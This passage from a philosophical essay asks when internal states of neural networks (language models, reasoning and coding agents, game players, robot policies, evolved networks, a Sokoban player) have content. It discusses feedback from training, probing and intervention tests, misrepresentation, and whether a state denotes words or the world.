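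Suppose two of eight answers are correct, and a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the model more likely to write answers like the correct ones. If all eight answers are correct or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean, and training on that question doesn't correct the model. A state that matters only for questions the model always gets right would therefore receive little feedback from this reward.

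When the check compares a final answer with a stored one, reinforcement learning resembles training on recorded data in two ways. The stored answer never changes, and, as in a bandit problem, the next question does not depend on how the model did on this one. But the model generates its own reasoning, and each step becomes input for later steps. Training on checked answers therefore meets both conditions that Butlin says are necessary for a language model to produce words for the sake of later ones: the training must let outputs affect later inputs, and it must evaluate whole sequences.

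Suppose a state in such a model seems to denote the digit to carry in an addition. If the state is wrong, the sum will usually be wrong and the model will lose the reward, so the reward depends on the relation between the state and the digit. If the problem is about apples, the reward does not depend on any apples. The reward may also depend on something other than the answer. Miahi and Belilovsky rewarded their models partly for correct formatting, so a state on the path could have been useful for formatting.

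A coding agent is a language model with tools for reading files, editing them and running programs. Its edits change how a program behaves, and it can use the resulting error messages to choose its next edit. If developers also train it on whether the finished program passes a set of tests, the test results affect its weights too. A state like the "error in code" feature that Templeton and colleagues found could then denote an actual fault, because a fault makes the tests fail. But if the tests use only positive numbers, a fault that affects only negative numbers doesn't reduce the reward. "Something that will fail the tests" would then explain the reward better than "fault".

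Other coding agents have no such history, because a developer has just connected a chat model to the tools. They have a feedback loop with their environment within each run, but no test result has ever adjusted their weights. According to an abstract on PhilPeople, Butlin raises a related doubt about whether systems built around a language model are agents at all, since they select their outputs by querying the model.

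Game-playing networks provide a clearer case of interaction. Butlin describes DQN, which learned to play Atari video games as well as people do. It received the pixels on the screen, chose joystick actions, and used changes in the game score as its reward. It learned by estimating the value Q(s, a) of each action a in each situation s, meaning the total reward likely to follow. After each action, it moved its estimate in the direction of an error:

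error = R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here R is the reward just received, s′ the new situation, a′ the best action available there, and γ a discount on later rewards.

Suppose all the estimates start at 0, γ is 0.9, and each update moves an estimate halfway. One action leads from situation 1 to situation 2 without earning points, and another then earns 10 points and ends the game. In the first game, the error for the later action is 10, so its estimate rises to 5. In the second game, the error for the earlier action is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, so its estimate rises to 2.25. The points have now corrected the estimate for an action that earned none. If a state in the network guided that action by tracking the position of a ball on the screen, the score depended on whether the state tracked the ball correctly. The ball in the game is therefore a good candidate for what the state denotes.

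A robot's *policy* is the network that turns its sensor readings into movements. If engineers train the policy by reinforcement learning on a physical robot, an internal state can come to denote a cup because the robot gets its reward only by picking one up. If they train it in a simulator, the rewards depend on simulated cups, and real cups matter only to the extent that the engineers modelled the simulator on them. A policy trained to copy recorded movements might move the robot exactly as one that had learned by trial would, but Butlin denies that such a mimic is an agent, because its learning did not respond to the results of its own outputs. When the mimic is in use, its movements change its camera input, so it still has a feedback loop within each run. A researcher cannot tell which kind of training a robot had by watching it move.

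| Network | What returns | What it corrects | Content it could fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | Error against a stored label | Probabilities of labels | Kinds of picture, as people label them |
| Language model trained only on text | Error against the actual next word | Probabilities of words | Words, grammar and whatever else in a text helps to predict the next word |
| Chat model tuned on human ratings | A score for its own answer | How likely it is to give such answers | What raters approve of, and facts that they check |
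| Reasoning model rewarded for checked answers | A pass or fail for its own answer | How likely it is to reason in that way | Numbers, logical relations and answer formats |
| Coding agent trained on test results | Error messages during the run, then test results | Its next edit, and in training its general way of editing | Properties of files and programs that affect the tests |
| Game-playing agent | The next screen and the change in score | The estimated value of each action | Objects and events in the game |
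| Robot policy trained by trial | New sensor readings and a reward | Movements | Objects that affect success, real or simulated |

The last column lists the content that the feedback could determine for a state on the path, without implying that any particular state has that content.

### Does gradient descent give states functions?

The image classifier and the text-only language model have no environmental loop in training, so on Dewey's or Bickhard's account, their training gives their states no content. On Shea's account, an outcome can also become a task function through learning from feedback, and philosophers disagree about whether training a neural network is learning of that kind.

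The usual method is *gradient descent*. For each weight w, the training program calculates how much the error L would change if w were slightly higher, then moves w a small step in the direction that reduces the error:

new w = w − η × ∂L/∂w

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step.

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training is a form of artificial selection. Weight configurations that reduce the error tend to persist, like traits that help an organism reproduce, so a configuration's function is whatever it does to reduce the error. They think it doesn't matter that mutations are random while training moves weights towards lower error, because both processes set a standard for normal and abnormal performance. I agree. If a breeder could calculate which gene to alter instead of waiting for a lucky mutation, the altered gene would still have a function.

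Butlin's account supports the same conclusion. He says that functions can arise wherever environmental feedback preserves or modifies a system's features. In AlexNet, for example, training tends to preserve the weights through which the "panda" pattern leads to the "panda" label. He denies that AlexNet is an agent or has goals, because agency and goals require learning that is sensitive to the later effects of outputs. But a heart has a function without being an agent, and the same could be true of AlexNet's "panda" pattern. Butlin adds that learning processes themselves have functions, because natural selection or a designer produced them. He takes this as a further reason to think that learning processes can set standards of success.

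One objection is that a text predictor's output has no consequences that could shape learning. The wall-avoiding unit survived because turning prevented collisions, but a text predictor's output never alters the next training input. A program just compares it with a word somebody has already written. A defender can reply that this comparison is a consequence, since the weights reduce the error and are kept because they reduce it. This seems to satisfy Shea's requirement that an outcome's past consequences explain why the system produces it now. But the outcome stabilised here is predicting text, so any function that a state acquires in this way is a contribution to predicting text.

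*Representational Explanation for Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, an abstract for a 2026 conference talk, raises a broader doubt about whether training such networks is genuine learning, or at least the kind of learning that can give states the function of representing. Even if it is, the training data consist of texts and photographs that people made, so a defender would have to show that training selected states for their relation to the world, not just to human representations of it. Calling the process "selection" does not settle this. The weight settings that Goldstein and Levinstein describe might have survived because they helped the model track bridges or because they helped it track the word "bridge", since either would reduce the error.

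Gradient descent also adjusts weights directly, but not states, and it adjusts all the weights together to reduce a single error. A state can be a by-product of weights that survived for some other reason, as a heart's thumping is a by-product of pumping. Even if we accept that the whole configuration has the function of predicting text, we still have to show what a particular state contributes to that prediction. I think this is the more serious problem for an interpretability researcher, since it would remain even if everybody agreed that gradient descent is selection.

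Another proposal bases functions on use instead of training. According to *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026), an AI system has the function of doing whatever people design, deploy or use it to do, and a component's function is what it contributes to that. If a company deploys a chatbot to answer factual questions, answering them is its function, even if it was trained only to predict the next word. Clint Hurshman had argued that the parts of an opaque network cannot get functions from engineers' intentions, because engineers do not know what the parts do. The paper's counterexample is Roman concrete. Minerals made it last in seawater by forming plate-like structures that resist fracture, so they served the builders' purpose even though the builders did not know about them.

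This proposal suits interpretability research, which often aims to explain how a model does its current task. It also allows for error, because a part that fails to make its contribution is malfunctioning. But it makes content depend on the user, so a researcher who relies on use should specify whose use they mean. If one company uses a frozen model to answer questions about bridges and another uses an identical copy to write fiction, the same state may have different functions in the two copies. The proposal also departs from Dewey's view that an idea is an instrument for the creature that has it. Shea could accept part of the proposal, since he also lets a designer's intention confer functions.

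### How many states lack a loop?

Nobody has counted how many internal states lack an environmental loop, in neural networks generally or in any large language model. The number of states depends on how researchers look for them, since a larger autoencoder has more features, and researchers would have to answer the questions about path and dependence separately for each state. Some networks are easy to classify. No state of a language model trained only on text had an environmental loop in training. In DQN, which learned each game from the score alone, every state that affected its choice of action had one. Many models learn from text first and from rewards later, and these are the difficult cases.

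The closest thing to evidence is measurements of how many *weights* the later training changes. Mukherjee and colleagues compared published models before and after reinforcement learning and found that 68.5% to 96.0% of the weights were unchanged. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model that went straight from text prediction to reinforcement learning, 86.0% were unchanged after more than 8,000 training steps. Supervised training on example answers left only 6 to 15% unchanged. They also followed one model's training in detail and reported that 72% of its weights never received an update, 8% received updates that cancelled out, and 20% changed.

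The measurements have problems, so they don't show that rewards failed to reach 72% of that model's states. Researchers commonly store weights in bfloat16, a format with few significant digits, so the gap between neighbouring values is larger for larger numbers. Mukherjee and colleagues counted two values as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001. Near 0.001, neighbouring bfloat16 values are only about 0.0000076 apart, so a weight could move to the next value and still count as unchanged. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a measure that allows for this and found that reinforcement learning with checkable rewards left 36 to 92% of weights unchanged, compared with 0.6 to 18.8% for supervised training. The difference between the two methods is therefore real, but the share that reinforcement learning leaves unchanged varies widely.

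Even a weight that has not changed may have received feedback. Miahi and Belilovsky trained five language models on mathematics problems. At each step, about 99% of the weights had a non-zero gradient, but about 99% of the weights that the model used stayed the same. This is because the training program keeps a precise copy of each weight, but the model runs on a rounded copy, which changes only when the precise value has moved by roughly 1/256 of the weight's size. For a weight of 0.02, this is about 0.00008. A typical step moves the weight by about 0.000003, so it would take around 26 steps in the same direction to change the rounded value. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) gives a similar explanation, in which nearly all the precise values can change while about 99% of the rounded weights stay the same.

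Zhu and colleagues likewise reject the idea that the unchanged weights had zero gradients. When they raised the learning rate, most of the apparent inactivity disappeared. They also found that training runs that started from the same model changed many of the same weights, even with different data and algorithms. In one layer, the overlap between runs was 55 to 60%, compared with the 37 to 47% expected by chance. Whether a weight changes therefore depends partly on the starting model, so a change is weak evidence that the weight has anything to do with the subject of the reward.

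The proportion of unchanged weights is also a poor guide to the kind of feedback a model received. Mukherjee and colleagues found that supervised training on a model's own answers, with the bad ones filtered out, left about 91% of the weights unchanged, while DPO on answers unlike the model's own left about 7% unchanged. They concluded that the main influence is how close the training data are to what the model already produces. The amount of training also matters, because *Sparsity Curse* (2026) found that reinforcement learning changes a growing share of the weights as it continues.

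Finally, a small share of changed weights could affect most of a model's states, because many weights contribute to each state. If a neuron has 4,096 incoming weights and 14% of them change, as in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, then about 573 of its inputs have new weights. Real changes are less evenly spread than this, and findings differ on where they fall. Mukherjee and colleagues found similar proportions in nearly every layer, whereas *Sparsity Curse* found most changes in the middle layers. Mukherjee and colleagues also found that the changes to a typical weight matrix, although few, had over 99% of the highest possible rank, so they can alter almost any direction of activity passing through the matrix. However, nobody has shown that changing a small share of weights alters what most of a model's states do.

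### Weights that training leaves alone

Feedback can also keep something as it is. Natural selection may preserve the shape of a wing for a million years because birds with other wing shapes leave fewer offspring, and this history gives the shape a function even though the shape hasn't changed. Similarly, a weight may stay at its value throughout reinforcement learning because a higher or lower value would earn less reward. The 8% of weights whose updates cancelled out may be examples, if rewards pushed them back whenever they moved. The past success of their values would then help explain why the weights still have them, which is what Shea requires.

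But a weight can also stay the same for reasons unrelated to its success. It may make no difference to the answers, or its updates may all go in one direction but each be too small to survive rounding. Many training methods also penalize moving away from the original model, which can keep a weight unchanged whether or not it helps earn reward. This penalty does not seem to explain most of the unchanged weights, since Mukherjee and colleagues found 69.8% of weights unchanged when they trained a model with it and 68.8% when they trained without it.

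In another experiment, the researchers repeated the training with every weight frozen except those that had changed the first time. For the model trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, this produced almost the same model, which scored slightly higher on a set of mathematics problems (72.2% compared with 69.8%). The frozen weights did not need adjusting, but they took part in every answer that earned a reward. If the researchers had scrambled them beforehand, the model could hardly have solved the problems.

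Philosophers disagree about whether such a contribution is enough for a function. Garson, in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, holds that a trait can get a function by helping its bearer persist, even without reproduction, as long as some members of a population last longer than others because of what they do. A network's weights are not obviously a population in this sense, because they do not compete for a place and training changes their values without removing any of them. We could treat the possible values of one weight as the competitors, but the weight never took most of those values, since the program only calculated what a small change would do. Shea does not require a population, so on his theory a weight could acquire a function by staying at a value that feedback favours.

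We can test whether rewards help explain a particular state by comparing the rewards the model gets with the state intact and with it altered. For example, a state in a coding agent might have formed during text prediction and seem to denote a missing bracket. If altering it makes the agent fail more tests, the state was probably contributing to the agent's rewards, so training would have tended to preserve it. If the test results don't change, the rewards are unlikely to explain why the state is there, even if every weight that produces it changed during training.

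## Testing whether a state plays the role and can be in error

A fall in rewards when researchers alter a state shows that the state was useful, but not what it denotes or whether it is ever wrong. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023), Jacqueline Harding gives three criteria for representation. A pattern of activity represents a property if it carries information about the property, the network uses that information to perform a task, and the pattern can misrepresent the property. Philosophers such as Shea already accept something like these criteria, and Harding offers them as building blocks for a theory of representation. She adds a definition of each criterion in terms of things a researcher can measure.

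### Harding's three criteria

Harding's main example uses BERT, a language model, with further training to classify sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical. Suppose it wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room", and a researcher suggests that it misclassified "waltzes" as a verb. Harding invented the case and does not claim that BERT works this way. To test the suggestion, the researcher picks a layer and records its activity h(s) for each sentence s. The earlier layers produce this activity, and the later layers use it to classify the sentence. The property Z is the word's part of speech.

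The activity carries *information* about Z if the researcher can train a successful probe, meaning one whose average error on new sentences is below some threshold. The error is the negative logarithm of the probability that the probe gives to the right label. A low error guarantees a minimum amount of information:

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h) ≥ H(Z) − average error

Here H(Z) is the uncertainty about the label before anyone looks at the activity, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If half the words are nouns and half are verbs, H(Z) is 1 bit, so a probe with an average error of 0.3 bits shows that the activity carries at least 0.7 bits of information about the part of speech.

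To test *use*, the researcher alters the activity so that it says less about Z, and checks whether the output gets worse. The difficulty is that nobody knows how the later layers read the activity, so Harding treats probes as stand-ins for them. An intervention a ablates Z only if it makes every plausible and successful probe g less certain:

H(g(a(h(s)))) > H(g(h(s)))

For example, a probe that gives "singular" a probability of 99% has an uncertainty of 0.08 bits, and one that gives it 50% has an uncertainty of 1 bit. The intervention must also leave the outputs of probes for all other properties roughly unchanged. Otherwise, a researcher who means to remove grammatical number might also disrupt the model's analysis of the sentence and attribute the resulting damage to the loss of number.

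The output also has to get worse in the way the hypothesis predicts. One of Harding's referees imagined a model that has to continue "the man with the children" and gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If ablating the hypothesized representation of number moves both to 50%, the model was using it. If the model switches to 99% "was" and 1% "were", its output may be worse, but it still reflects that the subject is singular.

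To test for *misrepresentation*, the researcher takes inputs on which the network fails and moves its activity towards the true label, again leaving other properties unchanged. Harding measures the distance from the truth with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for a single correct label is the negative log (base 2) of the probability the probes give that label. If the probes gave "noun" 20% before the intervention and 90% after, the distance falls from 2.32 bits to 0.15. If BERT is now more confident that the sentence is grammatical, the original activity misrepresented "waltzes".

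This last definition is too broad. If the probes were evenly split between noun and verb, and pushing the activity towards "noun" improved the verdict, the original activity would count as misrepresentation, even though a state that favours neither label is not mistaken. A researcher should therefore also check that the probes assigned high probability to the wrong label before the push.

No experiment can try every probe or hold every other property fixed. Harding suggests training several probes and treating them as a sample, and comparing each intervention with random changes of the same size. She also acknowledges that two properties may be so closely correlated that no intervention can change one without the other. It may then be indeterminate which of them the activity represents.

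### What probes and interventions leave open

Chalmers notes that probes provide evidence about what information a state carries, while interventions provide evidence about how the system uses it, so each method suits a different theory of content. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that if representing the world only requires carrying information about it, nothing special prevents a language model from doing so, and a good probe is direct evidence that it does. A functional-role theorist also needs evidence from interventions, because a state that affects nothing has no functional role.

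Even together, the two methods do not show that a state's relation to the thing the interpretation names explains the system's success. Harding sets this problem aside. She lets the researcher choose the task, and the properties she considers can all be properties of the text, such as a word's part of speech. On a feedback theory, the researcher must instead find a task that feedback has stabilised. BERT was trained to judge sentences, so that task qualifies, but as Harding says, people often want to explain how a model performs tasks that nobody trained it for.

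*Representation in large language models* (2025) objects to tying representation to a task at all, because we could then infer little about one task from a claim about another. This is a real drawback, but labels that ignore the task can mislead. Gurnee and colleagues swapped a "Spanish" direction, which affected a model's answers about a passage but not the language it wrote in, so a label that ignored the task would have been wrong.

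The same work also drops the misrepresentation criterion. It argues that a list of signs of representation does not need the criterion, because representation and misrepresentation do not explain success and failure on their own. Harding herself says that misrepresentation usually, but not always, makes performance worse. For example, a network that takes "waltzes" for a verb could still accept the sentence by luck. But a researcher who drops the criterion needs some other way to tell whether a state represents "horse" or "horse or cow at night".

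### Breaking the link

A theory that requires feedback needs a further test. The researcher breaks the link between the state and what it is said to represent, lets the system act, and checks whether the system's performance falls and whether its later activity corrects itself.

Imagine a robot arm that has learned, from rewards for lifting cups, to reach for whichever of two trays holds a cup. One of its internal states seems to denote the cup's position. The experimenters put the cup on the right-hand tray but alter the camera picture so that the cup appears on the left. The network then receives exactly what it would receive in an ordinary trial with the cup on the left, and only the cup has moved. They run 100 trials like this and 100 ordinary ones, then repeat both sets with the state disabled. They might get these numbers of successful lifts:

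| | Picture matches the cup | Picture shows the wrong tray |
|---|---|---|
| State working | 90 | 10 |
| State disabled | 50 | 50 |

Breaking the link reduces the robot's lifts by 80 when the state is working, but doesn't reduce them when the state is disabled. So the robot's reach depends on the cup through this state. If the lifts had dropped just as much with the state disabled, some other part of the network would have been passing on the false picture. An image classifier would do just as well on the altered pictures, because its right answer is whatever people call the picture, wherever the cup is.

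The test rules out the possibility that the network's success never depended on cups, but it does not settle whether the state represents "cup" or "cup-shaped outline". Neander's theory supports "cup-shaped outline" because the state responds to the outline, while Millikan's supports "cup" because the reward depends on the cup.

The experimenters then watch what happens after the gripper closes on nothing. They keep the picture the same, so that any change must come from the failed grasp. If the network has some memory of the last attempt, the state may fade or stop steering the arm, and the robot may try the other tray. If the network has no memory and its weights are fixed, the robot will keep reaching for the same tray. Bickhard would count this repetition against the claim that the state has content, but Millikan and Shea would not. If training continues, the missed rewards should weaken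 the state's influence on the arm, which is the adjustment that Dewey's account requires.

For interpretability in general, Williams and colleagues similarly recommend studying behaviour in edge cases and looking for patterns in how it breaks down. Breaking the link is a controlled way to produce such a case.

| Test | What a positive result supports | Theories it bears on | What it leaves open |
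|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, tried on new inputs | The state carries information about a property | Informational theories | Whether the network uses the information |
| Ablation, with other properties held fixed | The network uses the information in a task | Functional-role theories | Whether the state is ever wrong |
| Correction, on inputs where the network fails | The state misled the network | Shea's theory, if feedback shaped the task | Whether the property belongs to the world or only to the input |
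| Breaking the link while the system acts | Success depends on the thing named, through the state | Success semantics, Millikan's and Shea's theories | Whether past success explains why the state is there |
| Watching what follows a failure | The result comes back and changes what the state leads to | Dewey's and Bickhard's theories | Which of several things that occur together the state denotes |

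### Evolved networks and falling blocks

In an early experiment of this sort, *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks* (Marstaller, Hintze and Adami, 2012) placed a simulated agent, controlled by a network, on the bottom row of a grid 20 squares wide and 20 high. Blocks fell diagonally towards it, one at a time. The agent had to catch small blocks, two squares wide, and avoid large ones, four squares wide. It had four upward-pointing sensors, with a two-square blind spot in the middle. Only three of the eight possible sensor patterns showed which kind of block was falling, so the agent had to move, look again and remember what it had seen.

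The researchers wanted a measure that would not count a camera as representing its surroundings. A camera's internal states match the scene, but only because they copy what comes through the lens. They therefore measured what the internal states M share with the environment E beyond what the current sensor readings S already show:

R = H(E | S) − H(E | S, M)

If no sensor detects a block, and small and large blocks are equally likely, the sensors leave 1 bit of uncertainty about the block's size. An internal state that has stored the size correctly removes this uncertainty and contributes 1 bit to R. The camera scores 0. The researchers described the environment with only four yes-or-no facts: whether any sensor was active, which side the block was on, how big it was and which way it was moving.

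They then let networks evolve for 10,000 generations. In each generation, 100 networks faced all 80 possible starting positions, and the more successful ones left more copies, with random mutations. They repeated this process 200 times for each of two kinds of network. One was an ordinary artificial neural network that could also change its wiring. The other, which they called a Markov brain, consisted of logic gates that could compute any yes-or-no function of their inputs.

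On average, both performance and R rose over the generations in both kinds of network. But at the end of the 200 runs, performance and R were significantly correlated only in the Markov brains, at 0.55. The correlation in the neural networks was −0.10, which was not statistically significant. Eighteen of the Markov brains reached a perfect score, while the best neural network got 77 of the 80 cases right.

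Marstaller and colleagues suggest that forming memories was harder for the neural networks. The measurement may also be partly responsible. To calculate R, they reduced each neuron's continuous value to 0 or 1. They argue that this does not bias the result, but their proof holds exactly only when the divisions become very fine, and two categories is the coarsest possible division. If a neural network stored a block's size in the difference between 0.2 and 0.8, R would not have included that information.

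R is evidence about the information a state carries, but it is a strict measure because it excludes everything the sensors currently detect. The unit that made an agent turn at walls would score 0 if its activity depended only on what the sensors were detecting at that moment, yet on Shea's theory it denotes walls. A high R therefore suggests memory, but a state can have content even if its R is low.

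The evidence about use is more indirect. As the Markov brains evolved, their movements became harder to predict from the sensor readings one step earlier, which suggests that internal states had taken over part of the control. The researchers also describe a knock-out test, in which they force one node at a time to 0 or 1. If neither value changes the agent's score, the node is inert. The test can show that a node matters, but not what information about the block it contributes.

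The networks largely meet the conditions for feedback. Moving changes what the sensors detect, and whether the agent leaves descendants depends on the real size of the block. But adjustment happens only over generations, since no single network learns from a missed block. This is enough for Millikan's and Shea's theories, but not for Bickhard's.

Marstaller and colleagues say that a stored state can misrepresent, because it may persist when the sensors no longer support it, but they do not report testing this. One test would be to replace a small block with a large one without the sensors detecting the change. A network that relies on a stored size should then keep moving to catch the block and lose the trial. If it gets new readings in time and moves away, it has corrected itself.

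### Plans in a Sokoban player

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets and can easily get a box stuck for good. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network trained on the game planned ahead. The network had learned by trial and error over 250 million moves, without a built-in model of the game.

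Bush and colleagues looked for two properties of each square on the board: the direction from which the player would next step onto it, if it ever did, and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. A researcher can work out the right answers only by letting the game finish. The network's activity is laid out in a grid like the board, so they could train a small probe, with only 160 adjustable parameters, on the activity at each square alone. It did far better than a probe trained on the board itself. The probe's small size and this comparison matter because a powerful enough probe could learn to solve the puzzle by itself, and its success would then not be evidence about the network.

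To test for use, the researchers built levels that had a short solution and a longer one. The network normally takes the short one. They added the probe's "never" direction to the squares on the short route, and the direction that led into the long route to its first square. They counted a success only if the network then solved the level the long way. As a control, they added random directions of about the same size. They used 200 levels of each type and repeated the test with five separately trained probes, with these results:

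| Layer | Player's route: probe | Player's route: random | Box's route: probe | Box's route: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

In the first layer, the probe's directions succeeded for the box routes in 56.2% of cases, but random directions did so in 31.5%, so the probe's success rate alone overstates the evidence. For the player's route in the third layer, random directions succeeded in 27.8% of cases on average, with a standard deviation of 37.9 percentage points, so some must have worked much better than others. The evidence for use is strongest in that layer, where the probe's directions beat the random ones by more than 70 points on both routes. The random directions control for the size of a change but not for its side effects, since adding a probe's direction might also shift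 other properties that the network uses.

Bush and colleagues also intervened to encourage good moves in levels that the network could not normally solve, and report that its behaviour again changed as expected. This intervention is close to Harding's test for misrepresentation, because it moves a state towards the solution on inputs where the network fails.

Other experiments changed the level itself. In some hand-built levels, a wall appeared partway through and blocked an obvious route. The plan the probe read from the network first ran through the blocked square, then changed to go around it. When a wall disappeared, the plan changed to use the shorter route. These are examples, without success rates, but they show the right sequence, in which a state fits the level, stops fitting it when the level changes, and then fits it again.

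The network sees the whole board, though, so it could revise the plan because it saw the wall, before any push had failed. A stricter test would add an obstacle the network cannot see. The box would not move when the player pushed it, and the researchers could check whether the planned push faded while the visible board stayed the same. If it did, that would show that the result of an action can correct the state, which the test with a visible wall does not show.

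The kind of error to look for in the planning states also depends on whether they are predictions or intentions. Chalmers distinguishes a system's models of the world from its goals, and notes that the same proposition can occur in either. A state that marks "box pushed left from here" might be a prediction that the push will happen or an intention to make it happen. The interventions cannot show which it is, because the network carries out whatever plan it has and so makes the prediction come true. If the state is an intention and the push never happens, the state is unfulfilled rather than false. On either reading, the plan works only if the route is open, so "this route is open" is a better candidate for something the state can represent falsely. It is also the condition that success semantics would identify.

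### Steering a robot

Robots raise the same problem. Suppose a researcher finds a direction in a robot's network and labels it "fast", and the arm speeds up when the researcher turns it up. This is evidence that the direction affects movement, but not that it denotes speed, since a knob on an electric motor also changes speed without denoting it. The direction could also be a command, which is neither true nor false about how fast the arm is going.

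To test whether the direction denotes the arm's speed, the researcher could hang a weight on the arm so that it moves slowly while the camera and joint readings report the normal speed. If the direction keeps its usual value, the robot arrives late and knocks over a glass, and disabling the direction removes these extra errors, then the direction has misrepresented the arm's speed. If the robot then allows more time for its next movement, it has changed its behavior in response to the failure. If instead the value depends only on what the network is about to do, and the weight never affects it, "command to move fast" is a better label. Steering alone can't distinguish these two cases because it gives the same result in both.

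### Several meanings or one meaning and some mistakes

Researchers often find a unit that responds to several unrelated things and call it *polysemantic*, which means it has more than one meaning. John Wentworth and Steve Petersen question this inference in their dialogue *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*. Suppose a network has a state that denotes horses, but cows at night sometimes activate it by mistake. A researcher who looks for a state that is active when, and only when, there is a horse will not find one. The horse state will seem to denote horses and a few other things, when its responses to those other things are errors.

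To tell the difference, they draw on teleosemantics and suggest looking at what training optimised the state to do. Wentworth says in the dialogue that this is not necessarily the right solution, but it at least allows for error. Petersen warns that when a language model writes that Santa Claus exists, readers may call this false, but the model may have predicted the text well, which is what it was trained to do.

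A commenter on the dialogue replies that we don't need functions to find errors, because errors show up as failed predictions. Somebody sees an animal at night and is about to point a torch at it. If they expect brown fur and black-and-white patches with equal probability, "horse or cow at night" describes their state well. If they confidently expect a horse and the torch shows a cow, they were wrong. The commenter adds that people can mistake a comet for a star even when the mistake doesn't affect anybody's survival.

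The reply gives researchers something they can measure without knowing a network's history. It also fits Bickhard's view that a system detects its errors by comparing what it indicated with what it got. But the reply needs a state that counts as the prediction, and that state needs content too. If "black-and-white patches" is the content of another internal state, the same question arises about that state. This regress can end in a comparison with the next input, as it does in a language model's training, but then the only errors the comparison is certain to detect are errors about text. The comet example is not a strong objection to learning-based theories, since on Shea's account a person's state can acquire a function when the person learns to tell comets from stars, even if this never helps anyone survive.

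Another commenter proposes judging a response by whether later learning corrects it. If a state responds to a cow at night, a friend says "That was a cow; you can tell from the horns", and the state then stops responding to cows at night, the earlier response was a malfunction on this proposal. This is a useful test for a network that is still learning, because researchers can continue the training and see which responses disappear. It fails as a definition of error because it implies that a network with frozen weights could never be wrong, since nothing will ever correct it.

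Some states may also have several functions. A third commenter points out that a network could recognise objects perfectly with parts that respond to "horse or night cow or submarine", if it had enough of them and combined them well. Training acts on the whole network and does not push each part to respond to only one thing, so researchers cannot assume that every odd response is an error.

Harding's method offers a way to decide. The researcher suppresses the state only on the cows at night. If the network's performance improves, the response to cows was hurting it, and "horse" with some errors is the better description. If performance gets worse, the response was helping, and the state needs a broader label or a second one. If nothing changes, a later part of the network may already be correcting the mistake, or the response may never have affected performance. For a state that training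 has shaped, this is the same calculation that separated walls from shadows, except that nobody has specified in advance how much each kind of error harms the network's performance.

The researcher should first check that the odd response belongs to the network. One commenter notes that a sparse autoencoder's "cat" feature may respond to raccoons because of the autoencoder's training, even though the network's own cat detector does not. Finding the same response with a probe or a second autoencoder makes this explanation less likely.

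### Common mistakes

A probe can learn the task itself. Belinkov, in *Probing Classifiers* (2021), warns that it is unclear what a probe's success shows, and discusses a control called *selectivity*, in which the researcher trains the same kind of probe on randomly assigned labels. If the probe learns these almost as well as the real ones, it can memorise arbitrary labels, and its success on the real ones is weak evidence about the network. The Sokoban researchers' comparison with the visible board checks for a different problem, since a probe that cannot memorise random labels may still compute the property from information that is already plain in the input.

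An intervention can push activity outside its normal range. Holding Claude 3 Sonnet's Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its highest recorded value had a striking effect, but it put the model in a condition it had never been in during training. No feedback had shaped how the later layers would respond in that condition, so their response is weak evidence about the role that feedback gave the state. Copying in values that the network reached on other inputs is safer. For instance, a researcher could copy the activity from a run in which the cup was on the left into one in which it is on the right. If an effect appears only at extreme values, a researcher can report that the state is useful for steering the network, but needs other evidence to show what the state denotes.

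A label can also fit only the passages that activate a feature most strongly. Suppose a feature is active on 10,000 passages, and 98 of the 100 strongest are about a bridge, but only 400 of the other 9,900 are. The label then fits 498 passages, about 5%. As with the beaver's false alarms, that does not prove the label wrong. But the other 9,502 passages may be errors, useful responses to something else, or activity too weak to matter, and a list of the 100 strongest includes only two of them. A researcher can sample passages from every level of activity, suppress the feature on each group in turn, and see where the network's predictions improve, worsen or stay the same.

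## Deciding whether a state denotes words or the world

Even when a state affects what a network does, owes its role to feedback and is sometimes wrong, we may not know how far back in the chain of causes that produces it the thing it denotes lies. *Proximal* content is about something close to the state in that chain, such as pixels or words, while *distal* content is about something further back, such as a cup or a bridge. In a language model, the choice is usually between a text and what the text describes.

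### What a battery reading is about

When a laptop's battery indicator reads "84%", the reading carries information about several things. The screen's pixels are lit in a certain pattern. The program that draws the text has received the number 84. A chip in the battery has calculated 84 from its measurements of current and its record of the last full charge. And the battery is roughly 84% charged.

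The reading corresponds more reliably to the nearer links in this chain. An ageing cell, a faulty sensor or a hacked chip could make the reading differ from the actual charge, but very little could make the pattern the user sees differ from the pixels. If reliability alone determined content, the reading would be about the pixels.

One proposal from AI alignment research is that error-correcting machinery can keep a distant referent fixed. For example, a battery's designers know that sensors drift and cells age, so they build in ways to compensate. This is *reference maintenance*. On the proposal, the battery's reading is about whatever the compensation keeps it in line with, and the reading is faulty when it departs from that. Nobody has to intend the compensation, since evolved organs also compensate for disturbances.

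Suppose the battery held 50 watt-hours when new and now holds only 40. The user charges it fully and uses 8 watt-hours, which leaves 32, or 80%. If the chip still assumes a capacity of 50, it calculates 42/50 and the screen shows 84%. The reading is correct about the calculation and the number that reached the screen, but wrong about the charge. If the chip then measures the capacity again, the reading drops to 80%. The correction moves the reading towards the charge, which is a reason to say it was already about the charge before the correction.

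A sceptic can say that the chip compares its reading only with another measurement, such as the voltage, and never with the charge itself, so the reading may only be about whether two measurements agree. This is hard to rule out if there is a single check. But if the chip also uses temperature, and its makers tested it against how long laptops ran, the checks have little in common except that they all depend on the charge. Dretske relied on a similar idea when he required that a creature be able to learn new signs of the same thing.

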